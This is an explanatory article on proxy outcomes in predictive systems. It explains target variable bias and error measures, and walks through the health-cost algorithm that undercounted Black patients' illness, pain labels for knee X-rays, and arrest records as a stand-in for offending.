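# Proxy outcomes in predictions about people: how a measure that stands in for a moral goal shapes error and harm

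## Goals, proxy outcomes and scores

A proxy outcome is a recorded quantity that a predictive system learns to forecast in place of something nobody can record directly. Hospitals want to know which patients will need care, courts want to know which defendants will commit another crime, and employers want to know which applicants would do the job well. Their databases contain treatment costs, arrests and supervisors' ratings, so developers train systems to predict those instead. Other people read the predictions as if they were about need, crime and ability.

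*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses Y* for the *intended outcome*, which decision-makers care about, and Y for the *proxy outcome*, the record that a model predicts instead. Programmers also call the proxy outcome the *label*, since each past case in the training data has one. A systematic gap between Y* and Y is *target variable bias*. Random typing errors in a hospital's bills would mostly make a model's predictions less precise. But if the bills are consistently too low for one kind of patient, the predictions will be too low for those patients too, and checking them against more bills will not reveal the error.

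Psychologists faced this problem long before anyone trained a model on hospital bills. They can't check an anxiety test against anxiety itself, only against other signs of it, such as sweating palms or what a student's friends say about how tense he is. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) called such an attribute a construct, and the degree to which a test captures it *construct validity*. They held that the issue arises whenever testers accept no available criterion as fully defining the quality they want to measure. They also pointed out that the criterion can be as flawed as the test. In one of their examples, a psychiatrist rates an easy-going patient as "rigid" largely because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. A researcher who checks a test of rigidity against that rating is comparing two weak signs of rigidity.

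Steven Kerr's *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (1995), an updated version of his 1975 essay on badly designed rewards, describes an insurance company that wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately and measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers who received too little complained, but those who received too much mostly kept quiet, and new staff soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" Among the causes Kerr lists is a "fascination with an 'objective' criterion", by which he means managers' preference for simple standards they can count. Training a model on a proxy outcome creates much the same problem, and makes it worse because the insurance clerks could at least guess what their employer hoped for, while a model learns only from the recorded outcomes.

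### From a goal to a decision

Suppose a health system runs a care programme in which nurses keep in close touch with a limited number of patients. Seven links connect the programme's purpose to a patient getting a place, and somebody makes a choice at each one.

The first step is to choose a *moral goal*, the value that the decision should serve. Here, the people who fund and run the health system set the goal, which is to meet medical need. They may also have other goals, such as lowering hospital bills. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) notes that goals often conflict in ways that more data cannot resolve. Future spending is a proxy when the goal is to meet need, but for a programme that exists to save money, it is close to being the intended outcome itself.

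The next element is the intended outcome, the fact about a person that the goal makes relevant. For the care programme, it might be whether a patient will be seriously ill in the coming year in a way that extra nursing could ease. Managers and clinicians would normally define this outcome, and they can easily leave it vague. Even a careful definition leaves out part of the goal. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a college that reduces the purposes of higher education to its students' future grades. Researchers call this problem *omitted payoff bias*, meaning that the predicted outcome leaves out effects of the decision that people care about.

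Data scientists often choose the proxy outcome, which has to be something already recorded in a database. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and health care about how they pick what to predict. The interviewees weighed validity (whether the outcome captures the concept) against how well a model could predict the outcome, how simple it was, whether it would carry over to other sites, and how much money and staff time it would require. They tended to compromise on validity but not on predictive performance. One decided whether a project should go ahead by using a fixed cut-off of 0.7 on a common measure of ranking accuracy, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. No comparable number exists for validity, which probably explains much of this tendency. Another interviewee proposed predicting whether students' college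 grades would pass a certain average because other teams had done so. The pressures they describe are easy to recognise, but fifteen people recruited through the researchers' professional networks cannot show how common these practices are.

Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, spent six months with a corporate data science team and found that data scientists and others on a project negotiate the problem as they work, adjusting the objective and the data to fit each other. They rarely work out the moral side explicitly. For example, an employer might start out wanting personable sales staff, find that nobody can measure "personable", and end up predicting sales figures.

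The *inputs* are the facts about a patient that the model uses, such as age, diagnoses and earlier visits. Data scientists select them from what the health system already stores, within any legal and policy limits. A doctor usually has more information, including things like a test result from this morning or something the patient said on the phone.

The model computes a *score* from the inputs, usually an estimated probability. The developers choose the type of model and the measure of success, and the training procedure then fits the model to the data. In this programme, a score of 0.8 means an estimated 80% chance of high spending. A doctor who sees "risk: 0.8" on the clinic's screen may reasonably read it as an 80% chance of serious illness, but nobody has estimated the chance of illness.

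A *threshold* turns the score into a recommendation. The system usually flags everyone whose score is at or above a fixed number, a rule that *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) states formally. Clinicians may help data scientists choose that number. It can also depend on the budget. If the programme has 150 places, the threshold is the 150th highest score.

In the last step, a doctor or nurse sees the flag and decides whether to enrol the patient. A decision that departs from the recommendation is an *override*. Whether staff override too rarely or too often is a separate problem from whether the score is good. The decision also affects the patient's later records. Guerdan and colleagues observe that enrolment can raise a patient's medical costs while improving the patient's health. The proxy outcome may therefore get worse for the patients the programme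 is helping.

An outsider sees only the score and flag that such a system produces. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, want auditors to identify who selected the objective, which alternatives those people considered and why they thought the proxy represented the goal. Their leading example is a commercial algorithm in US health care that was "competently predicting the wrong thing" because it predicted spending when its users wanted to predict need for care.

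### Two meanings of "proxy"

Writers on algorithmic fairness also use "proxy" for an input that stands in for a protected trait, meaning a characteristic such as race or sex on which the law forbids basing decisions like whether to lend. Suppose a lender removes race from its data but keeps the applicant's postcode. Where housing is segregated, postcode carries much of the same information, so the lender's model may turn down many of the people it would have turned down had it used race. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* discusses this case as the proxy problem. Spending in the care programme is a different kind of proxy, an outcome that stands in for a goal.

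*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) treats bad labels and proxies as separate faults in data, and uses the word "proxies" only for inputs that correlate with protected attributes. How strong the correlation must be is disputed. Sharma, who works at the lender Upstart, proposes in *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) a test of an input's "proxy capacity", the extent to which someone could reconstruct the protected attribute from it. An average measure of the link can miss this. For example, if a yes/no entry is "no" for everybody outside a group and "yes" for a few of its members, it is a weak guide to membership on average, but every person with a "yes" can be identified as a member. Philosophers also disagree about whether correlation is the right criterion. On one view set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an input is a proxy for race only if it predicts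 the outcome solely through its link with race. Postcode would then not be a proxy for race in lending, since it also tracks wealth and income.

It is useful to keep the two meanings of "proxy" apart because they call for largely separate repairs. The care programme's model would still predict spending if postcode were deleted from its inputs, and postcode would still be an input if the model predicted a better measure of illness instead.

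The same measure can be both an input and an outcome, as when a model uses past arrests to predict a future arrest. An outcome can also disadvantage a protected group even when none of the inputs is suspicious. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a hypothetical company that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, that definition counts against them even when they do the rest of the job better than their colleagues. Passi and Barocas add that an employer could choose such an outcome on purpose, as cover for discrimination. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, calls acceptable stand-ins for the intended outcome "permissible" proxies, and calls quantities that nobody should use as a target of prediction,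 such as race or gender, "impermissible" ones.

### Four measures from one table

Most arguments about whether a score is accurate or fair depend on a few fractions. Suppose a system scores 500 people and flags 120 of them, and 100 of the 500 turn out to have the outcome.

| | Has the outcome | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 360 | 380 |
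| Total | 100 | 400 | 500 |

The *false negative rate* (FNR) is the share of people with the outcome whom the system fails to flag (20 out of 100, or 20%). The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of people without the outcome whom it flags (40 out of 400, or 10%). The *positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the outcome (80 out of 120, or 67%). Accuracy is the share of all people whom the system sorts correctly (440 out of 500, or 88%). This sounds better than it is, because a system that flagged nobody would reach 80%.

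The denominator matters in each fraction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the false positive rate as the wrongly flagged people divided by all flagged people, which here would be 40 out of 120, or 33%. In the standard terminology that Mitchell and colleagues tabulate, that quantity is the false discovery rate. The false positive rate is the chance that the system flags someone who doesn't have the outcome, which matters to a person in that position. A doctor who knows only that the system has flagged a patient wants the positive predictive value.

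*Calibration* brings in a second group. A score is calibrated if people who receive the same score have the outcome equally often, whichever group they belong to. In the table, 67% of flagged people have the outcome and about 5% of unflagged people do. If another group has 90 flagged members, calibration requires about 60 of them to have the outcome, and it requires about 5% among that group's unflagged members. With finer scores the same condition applies at every level. (A stricter version also asks the score to equal the frequency, so that 30% of the people who score 0.3 have the outcome.)

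Calibration is worth having, but it guarantees less than it seems to. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores applicants by neighbourhood alone, ignoring income and credit history. If majority and minority borrowers within each neighbourhood default at similar rates, the scores are calibrated, yet the bank can still refuse creditworthy minority applicants because they live in neighbourhoods with high default rates.

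### Two groups with equal need

All four measures depend on the column headed "has the outcome", which in practice the analyst fills in from the record because there is no other source. An invented example shows how much this can hide. Two groups have 500 people each, and 100 people in each group need care. Of those 100, 90 in group A show up as high spenders in the records but only 60 in group B do, perhaps because people in group B find it harder to get to a doctor and so spend less. To keep the sums simple, the example assumes that nobody who is well has high spending, though in real records some do. It also assumes a model that predicts the spending record perfectly.

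| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 500 | 500 |
| People in need | 100 | 100 |
| People in need whom the record reveals, and the model flags | 90 | 60 |
| Accuracy against the record | 100% | 100% |
| False negative rate against the record | 0% | 0% |
| False negative rate against need | 10% | 40% |

When judged against the record, the model has error rates of zero and a positive predictive value of 100% in both groups, and it is perfectly calibrated. An auditor with access only to spending data would pass it on every measure, and might add that group B appears healthier because 12% of its members have high spending, compared with 18% in group A.

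Measured against need, the model misses 10 people in group A and 40 in group B. Group B has half of the need but gets only 60 of the 150 places. Calibration also fails, but only among people without a flag. Everyone with a flag is in need in both groups, while about 2% of the unflagged people in group A (10 of 410) and about 9% of those in group B (40 of 440) need care. A nurse who treats "not flagged" as reassuring will therefore be wrong much more often about patients in group B.

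More data of the same kind would not help, because the model has already learned everything the record contains. A new test set would not help either. Passi and Barocas point out that when the same process produces the training and test labels, the results measure how well the model predicts the label and do not show where it is wrong about the true outcome.

The test can even favour the worse of two models. Suppose a second model flags the same 150 people as the perfect predictor, plus 30 of the 40 people in group B whose need is missing from the record. Measured against the record, those 30 are false positives, so the second model is 97% accurate and the perfect predictor is 100% accurate. Measured against need, the second model is 98% accurate across the 1,000 people and misses 10 people in each group, while the perfect predictor is 95% accurate and misses 40 people in group B. A buyer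 who compared the two on spending data would still choose the perfect predictor.

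## Choosing which outcome to predict

Real records contain a close counterpart to the two groups with equal need. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to find patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. Outsiders can rarely examine them because the companies keep the details secret, but these researchers had the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the outcome it predicted and the patients' later health records, all from one large academic hospital.

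The sample covered insured patients from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. The algorithm predicted each patient's total medical spending for the coming year from the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs, but not race. The hospital ranked patients by that prediction. Those above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for enrolment. For those above the 55th, the hospital sent each patient's primary care doctor background information and asked the doctor to consider the programme.

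### Equal costs, unequal illness

The algorithm's spending predictions were close to calibrated for both Black and White patients. At the median score, later costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059.

Then the researchers compared the health of Black and White patients with equal scores. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients were also sicker at a given score by laboratory results and vital signs, which depend less on what a doctor chose to diagnose. They had higher blood pressure, worse control of diabetes, more severe kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol.

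The explanation is that the health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients who were equally ill. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost about $1,801 less a year. The gap was $1,144 when the researchers held the specific illnesses constant. The overall averages don't show this gap. Black patients in the sample cost more on average, $8,442 a year against $7,540, because they were sicker, with 1.9 active conditions against 1.2.

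Because of that shortfall, a model that predicted cost accurately had to give Black patients lower scores, on average, than equally ill White patients. Suppose, for simplicity, that each extra condition adds $3,600 to a yearly bill and that a Black patient's bill is $1,800 lower than that of an equally ill White patient. The Black patient would then need half a condition more, on average, to reach the same bill, so a model that forecasts both bills correctly would give the same score to a sicker Black patient and a healthier White one. Leaving out race did not prevent this, because the other inputs carried enough information to predict the lower spending.

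### A swap and a retraining

The researchers used a simulation to measure the size of the gap. They set a cutoff at the 97th percentile and compared White patients just above it with Black patients just below it. Where the White patient had fewer chronic conditions, they swapped the two. They repeated this until the patients at the cutoff were equally ill, which raised the Black share of patients above it from 17.7% to 46.5%.

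No working algorithm could be expected to reach 46.5%, because the swaps relied on the conditions patients had in the year being forecast, which nobody knows when the scores are calculated. The reported change refers to automatic selection in a hypothetical world where equal scores meant equal health. It is easy to mistake for the expected result of fixing the algorithm because the paper's abstract describes it as a change in the share of Black patients "receiving additional help".

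To see what changing the label could achieve with information available in advance, the researchers trained three new models on two thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The models differed only in the outcome they predicted, and again none used race. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up in the year. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

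| Outcome used as the label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Retraining raised the share of Black patients from 14.1% to 26.7%. The 14.1% differs from the simulation's 17.7% because it comes from a new cost model that the researchers fitted to the hospital's own patients, whereas the simulation started from the commercial algorithm's scores.

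Obermeyer and colleagues describe the three models as performing about equally well, and in percentage points the differences are small. But the top group under the chronic-conditions label had about 40% more of the illness than the top group under the cost label (14.8% against 10.5%). If the purpose of the programme is to reach sick people, that is a large gain in accuracy, and it came along with the change in racial composition. The price was a worse forecast of total spending, which matters to whoever sets the budget. (*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) reanalysed a public version of the data and kept cost as the label, but with fewer inputs.)

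### What doctors and the manufacturer changed

The algorithm did not make the final decision for most patients, so doctors could correct it. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the programme had enrolled the same proportion of people at each score level but picked them at random, an estimated 18.3% would have been Black.

The paper concludes that doctors redressed a small part of the bias. This may overstate their effect, since the paper's own test of the 0.9-point difference gives a p-value of 0.83, so chance could easily produce a gap this size. Administrative rules, such as which practice a patient attended, also affected who enrolled, so doctors' judgement may not explain the difference. In a simulation where the programme picked the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level, 26.9% of those enrolled were Black, and the programme reached 6.4%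 of all active chronic conditions, compared with 3.3% in reality. The simulation can't explain why doctors corrected so little; trials that vary what staff see are better suited to that question.

The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on its own national data covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and found the same pattern. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost, keeping the inputs and the training process the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

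That is strong evidence that changing the label can remove most of this bias without new statistical methods, but it comes from a test on past records. When the paper appeared, the company still planned to introduce the improvements in a later version. The 84% does not measure how many more Black patients got a place or became healthier.

### Label choice bias outside the cost case

*Label choice bias* is a difference in how a system treats groups that results from its developers' choice of proxy outcome. A simple test from the 2019 paper is to train two models on different labels, set the cut-offs so that both flag about the same number of people, and compare the Black share of each flagged group. If the shares differ, the choice of label affects who gets help. The test does not show which label is better, because that depends on the purpose of the programme.

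Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) argue in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* that bias from the choice of outcome is distinct from other sources of algorithmic bias and harder to detect. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) explain why in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide for health organisations. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, have the right target but perform worse on Black patients, and this can be discovered by comparing their readings with true blood oxygen. A model that predicts cost passes the equivalent check against actual costs, so its fault appears only when someone specifies what it ought to predict and measures it against that.

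The playbook gives several other examples. Clinics try to predict which patients will choose not to turn up, but their records of missed appointments also include people who wanted to come and had no way of getting there. Models meant to predict the onset of a disease often predict whether a provider will bill an insurer under that disease's code. Emergency departments sort patients partly by how many resources a nurse expects them to use, although the purpose is to find those who need immediate attention.

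The label can also be an expert's opinion. Radiologists rate knee arthritis from X-rays on a standard scale, the Kellgren–Lawrence grade. Its developers worked with white British patients decades ago, so it may miss physical causes of pain in other people. Black patients report much more knee pain than other patients with the same grade, but researchers have tended to look for the cause outside the knee, for example in stress.

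A team that included two of the cost study's researchers tested this idea by training a neural network on 25,049 knee X-rays from 2,877 people. They used each patient's own report of pain in that knee as the label, instead of the more conventional radiologist's grade. They then tested the network on 1,295 other people, among whom Black patients scored 10.6 points worse on the pain scale than the rest. Adjusting for the radiologists' grades reduced this gap by 9%, to 9.7 points, while adjusting for the network's score reduced it by 43%, to 6.1 points.

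Stress and isolation can make pain worse, which could make patients' reports of pain a poor standard for a medical measurement. The design deals with much of this problem by giving the network only the X-ray, so it can learn to predict only the part of the pain that corresponds to something visible in the image. The network might still have inferred a patient's race from the image and predicted pain from that, but the researchers found that it also predicted pain better than the grades did within racial groups.

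The network explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grades, and nobody could identify which features of the knee it was using. The people in the training data mattered as well as the label. When the researchers removed all Black patients from the training set, the network accounted for about 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grades did, compared with about 4.9 times for networks trained on mixed sets of the same size. In a simulation, using the network's score to define severe arthritis doubled the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for replacement surgery, from 11% to 22%. The team did not observe surgeons' decisions, so this is a guess about access to surgery.

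### The case for predicting cost

Developers have good reasons to choose cost as the label. Obermeyer himself, in Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, called it "a very efficient way to summarize how many health care needs someone has". Health has many dimensions, and spending combines them into a single number. Cost is also available in many datasets and needs no cleaning. The manufacturer was following industry practice, too. When the Society of Actuaries, a professional body, compared ten widely used algorithms in 2016, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

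*Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) notes that some developers predict cost because they want to lower total spending, not as a stand-in for need. Even so, total cost is probably the wrong label for them. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, care management saves money mainly by preventing the acute crises that put people in hospital, and it increases some other spending, such as on primary care and help at home. A manager who wants savings should therefore look for avoidable costs. High total spending can have other causes, including moderate use of expensive procedures, as Hilltop Institute's *The Hilltop Pre- Models In Brief* (2023) points out. Care management will not make a planned operation cheaper. In the retraining results, the total-cost model's top group accounted for much less illness than the chronic-conditions model's top group, but barely more of the avoidable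 costs (18.7% compared with 18.2%). The model trained on avoidable cost reached 21.5%.

Chronic conditions have their own flaws as a label. A simple count gives an underactive thyroid the same weight as heart failure. The count also depends on diagnosis, and Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge in their playbook that a patient has to show up before anyone can diagnose an illness or measure blood pressure. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a model trained to predict whether a doctor had diagnosed diabetes, using age, race or ethnicity, and body mass index. The model underestimated the risk of diabetes in every group, especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients.

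The number of diagnosed chronic conditions is a better label than cost for a programme about illness, but it is still a proxy. If doctors miss more illness in Black patients, the true difference in health at the 97th percentile was wider than the recorded 4.8 conditions for Black patients against 3.8 for White patients, and a model that predicts diagnosed conditions still ranks some Black patients too low.

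### Need is not the same as benefit

A patient can be very ill and gain nothing from a care programme. The programme's benefit to a patient is the amount by which it lowers their chance of a hospital crisis. If it would lower one patient's risk from 60% to 55% and another's from 30% to 15%, a model that predicts risk ranks the first patient higher, although the second would benefit three times as much. Changing the label from cost to illness doesn't fix this, because both labels measure how a patient is likely to fare rather than how much the programme would help.

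The people who build these tools know about the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues write that health systems assume the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, which turns a hard question about cause and effect into a prediction problem. *Risk Score Specifications and Codebook for The Hilltop Institute's Pre- Models* (Goetschius, Barefoot and colleagues, 2026) openly makes the same assumption for the risk scores that Maryland produces for patients in Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, and Medicare, which mainly covers people over 65. A footnote cites evidence that the assumption does not hold equally for everyone. Proactive care for high-risk patients reduced avoidable hospital stays, emergency visits and readmissions in Medicaid but not in Medicare.

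There is still a sensible argument for ranking by risk. A programme cannot lower someone's chance of a crisis by more than the chance they started with. In the hypothetical list of patients that Goetschius and colleagues use to explain their scores, one type of patient has a 75% risk of an avoidable hospital event, the next has 15%, and most have less than 1%. Even the best programme could lower the risk of patients in the last group by less than one percentage point. Risk is therefore a good guide to who can safely wait, but a much weaker guide to which of the people near the top should get the limited places.

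Estimating benefit directly requires comparing similar people with and without the programme, ideally in a trial that assigns places at random. Few routine databases contain such a comparison. Without one, need is a reasonable substitute where clinicians have reason to believe that the sickest patients still respond to help. The main finding of the 2019 study holds despite this objection, since patients with the same score were not equally ill. But nobody measured what the programme would have done for the Black patients whom the algorithm ranked too low, so the study cannot be used to estimate the harm to their health.

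### Labels in use in 2025 and 2026

Some large public programmes have stopped predicting cost. As of January 2026, Maryland scores about 2.1 million people in Medicare and Medicaid on their risk of specific health events, such as avoidable hospital visits. Predicting these events fits the purpose of care management better than predicting spending does. However, the events are still recorded only when people use services, so someone who becomes dangerously ill and never reaches a hospital will not count as having had one.

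California has gone further with an algorithm called Risk Stratification, Segmentation, and Tiering (RSST), which its Department of Health Care Services (DHCS) uses to assign a monthly risk level to each member of Medi-Cal, the state's Medicaid programme. According to DHCS's *RSST At A Glance*, the algorithm looks for future adverse health outcomes, underuse of needed care, and social risk factors. Looking for underuse responds directly to a weakness of models that predict spending, in which a patient who rarely sees a doctor tends to look healthy. DHCS's *About RSST* describes not using services a member probably needs as a sign of hidden need, so low use can count in favour of contacting someone. But the department has to estimate which services a person needs from their records, which may be thin for people who underuse care.

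Health plans will have to assess every member whom RSST puts in the high-risk tier, but they can also use their own tools to find others. DHCS left the starting date to a policy guide due in July 2026 and promised plans at least six months from then to prepare.

Elsewhere, cost remains a common standard. The federal CMS-HCC score, which health plans use widely, predicts the next year's spending from diagnosis codes and a few demographic facts. Newer AI tools are often judged against it by the same measure. Managed Healthcare Executive's *AI Helps Managed Care Identify High-Risk Patients Sooner and More Precisely* (2025) reports on a software company's conference poster about a model that used clinical notes, laboratory results and social factors. Part of the evidence that the model was better was that patients in its high-risk group cost an average of $31,078 a year, compared with $22,219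 in the CMS-HCC group. The article also cites earlier research on more than 61,000 Medicaid members in which an AI model found 41% of the most expensive patients and a standard model found 29%. These may be real improvements in forecasting spending, but they do not establish that the tools find more people in need.

A 2026 review, *Advancing health equity in proactive health management*, likewise describes spending and the number of visits as frequent stand-ins for health. These examples don't show what proportion of tools uses each label, but they do show that a buyer in 2026 cannot assume that "risk" in a product's description means risk to health, or that every vendor has learned the lesson of 2019. The playbook describes a team that, when asked for the exact variable its software predicted, said "risk". The developer's promotional material identified the variable as total medical spending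 over one year.

### Comparing candidate outcomes

An organisation can repeat the retraining experiment for its own programme. It should first write down the decision and the intended outcome in ordinary words, before anyone looks at what the database contains. It should then list the recorded outcomes that could stand in for the intended one and note who might be missing from each record. For a care programme, the list might include total spending, avoidable spending, active chronic conditions and poorly controlled blood sugar.

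Clinicians can suggest outcomes that data scientists might not think of. In a project on triage, Obermeyer and colleagues asked emergency doctors and experienced nurses which conditions they would not want to miss. Doctors and data scientists then translated the answers into diagnoses, laboratory tests and outcomes that the hospital already recorded. Using these measures, they found that the existing triage tool caught critical conditions much more reliably in White patients than in Black patients.

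The team then trains one model for each outcome and keeps everything else the same, including the patients, the inputs and the number of places. Otherwise, a difference between two lists of selected patients may not come from the labels. The team should compare how ill the selected people are by several measures, including some that no model was trained to predict, because each model usually does best on the outcome it was trained on. It should also compare what share of the selected people comes from each group. The people who appear on one list but not another deserve the closest look. A doctor who reads some of their files can often judge whether the cost model has selected someone with an expensive planned operation and passed over someone with uncontrolled diabetes.

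Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, turned this comparison into a formal method and tried it on an artificial dataset that Obermeyer's team had released to mimic the hospital's records. They also gave each patient a weighted average of three predictions, for total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions, and searched for the weights that would put the most Black patients in the top 3%. The resulting weights were 5% for total cost, zero for avoidable cost and 95% for chronic conditions. The choice of label mattered more than the choice among nearly equally accurate models for a single label. Their measure of how many selections could flip was nearly 5% across labels, but not much above 2% for any single label.

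Searching for the weights that select the most Black patients shows how many a programme could select by changing the weights. It would be a poor way to choose a label, because a programme that exists to meet need should weight outcomes by how well they reflect need. If the people in charge disagree about the weights, the same method can narrow the dispute. When Watson-Daniels and colleagues selected the top 10% of patients, more than half of those selected kept their places under every possible weighting. A programme could enrol these patients straight away and debate only the others.

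## Tracing how records differ from what happened

After choosing a label, a team still has to find out how the label's values got into the database. An arrest appears there only if an officer made it, and a missed court hearing appears only if a judge had released the defendant. By asking who acted, and on what information, the team can often work out whose records are wrong and whether they overstate or understate what happened.

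Guerdan and colleagues organise this search with a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one thing to another means the first influences the second. The diagram contains the intended outcome (Y*), the proxy outcome (Y), the recorded facts a model can use (X), the facts a decision-maker knew but nobody recorded (Z), and the decision (D). They use it to distinguish five sources of target variable bias: outcome measurement error, intervention effects, selective labels, selection bias and confounding.

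*Outcome measurement error* needs only the arrow from Y* to Y. The record captures an event imperfectly, as when a person commits an offence but police never make an arrest. If police miss half of all offences, regardless of who commits them, every estimated risk will be about half its true value, but the model can still rank people correctly. If the share they miss varies by neighbourhood or race, the ranking goes wrong too.

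### Arrests as a record of offending

Many risk tools in US courts use a new arrest as the outcome to predict. Criminologists widely accept that arrests are a poor measure of drug offences and other low-level crime. Police discover much of this crime through patrols and stops, so the number of arrests depends on where officers look.

Lum and Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016) compared drug arrests in Oakland, California, with an estimate of drug use based on a national health survey. Two clusters of neighbourhoods, largely poor and non-white, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside them, but the estimated rate of drug use was fairly uniform across the city. The comparison assumes that the national survey results apply to local residents. It also assumes that people commit drug offences where they live, as Lum acknowledges in *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias*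 (2016), a summary for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. These assumptions would have to be very wrong to explain a gap of that size.

Arrests for violent crime seem to be a safer measure of offending than arrests for minor crime, so researchers who check risk tools for racial bias have often used them, with good reason. The racial make-up of violent offenders in victims' reports roughly matches that of the people police arrest for violent crimes. Officers also have less discretion over violent crimes than over minor ones, and several earlier studies found that police were less likely to arrest Black violent offenders than White ones.

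Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, examined this view using about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. They kept incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or White, and calculated how often these led to an arrest.

| Offence | Arrest rate, White offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
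|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

For every type of offence, police were more likely to make an arrest when the offender was White, the opposite of what the drug evidence would lead one to expect. Geography explains much of the difference. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, 54% led to an arrest, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's simple assaults by Black offenders and only 5% of those by White offenders, so the statewide arrest rate was 20 percentage points higher for White offenders.

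The researchers offer two possible reasons for low arrest rates in places where more of the offenders are Black. Police may put less effort into solving the less serious crimes against Black victims, or residents with a long experience of heavy policing may be less willing to help them. The data aren't enough to determine whether either explanation is right. Some of the variation in arrest rates may also come from departments that report incidents only when they make an arrest.

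Whatever the reason, these differences distort risk scores. Suppose two men each have a 40% chance of committing one more assault. At the arrest rates above, the man in Nashville has about a 22% chance of a new arrest and the man in Memphis about 10%. A model that predicts arrests accurately in both cities will give the man in Memphis about half the risk score. Since few rapes lead to an arrest, a tool that predicts any violent arrest will also underestimate the risk from people whose next offence would be a rape.

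The common view is still partly right, because the racial gaps for murder and rape are small and nothing in these figures resembles the pattern in Oakland's drug arrests. But even if offenders in two racial groups were arrested at similar average rates, arrest could still measure violence better for some of them than for others. When Fogliato and colleagues tried to isolate the role of race statistically, the association between race and arrest changed in size and even direction depending on which incidents they included. Police were typically more likely to arrest White offenders than Black ones when the victim was White, but the association was weaker or reversed when the victim was Black, so no single correction for race could fix records like these. The study also covers only crimes that police knew about, and victims in the United States reported only about two in five violent crimes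 in 2019.

The effect of hidden offending on risk scores is harder to measure. In *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment*, Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024) reviewed the evidence on arrests as a measure of crime and found that little research had tried to measure the resulting bias in risk tools. In one attempt, *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) calculated the scores that four tools would give to people with arrest records in Harris County, Texas. Black people scored 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points higher than White people of the same sex with similar ages and arrest records.

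They then estimated each group's offences by dividing its arrests by the share of its offences that, according to national surveys, lead to arrest. If police make one arrest for every 50 drug offences in one group and one for every 100 in another, the same number of arrests implies twice as many offences in the second group. When the researchers matched people on these partly simulated offence records, the gap grew to between 4.5 and 11 points. The exact figures depend on what people admit in surveys and on how the researchers distributed the hidden offences, but they show how a comparison based on arrests can make a tool look fairer than it is.

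The most direct remedy for measurement error is to find out the true outcome for a sample of people and use it to correct the records of everyone else. *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026) describes this approach, which works only if errors in the sample resemble errors elsewhere. It also proposes using a second measure that tracks the outcome but is not affected by whatever distorts the main record. Judging whether a measure meets that condition requires knowing how both records are produced.

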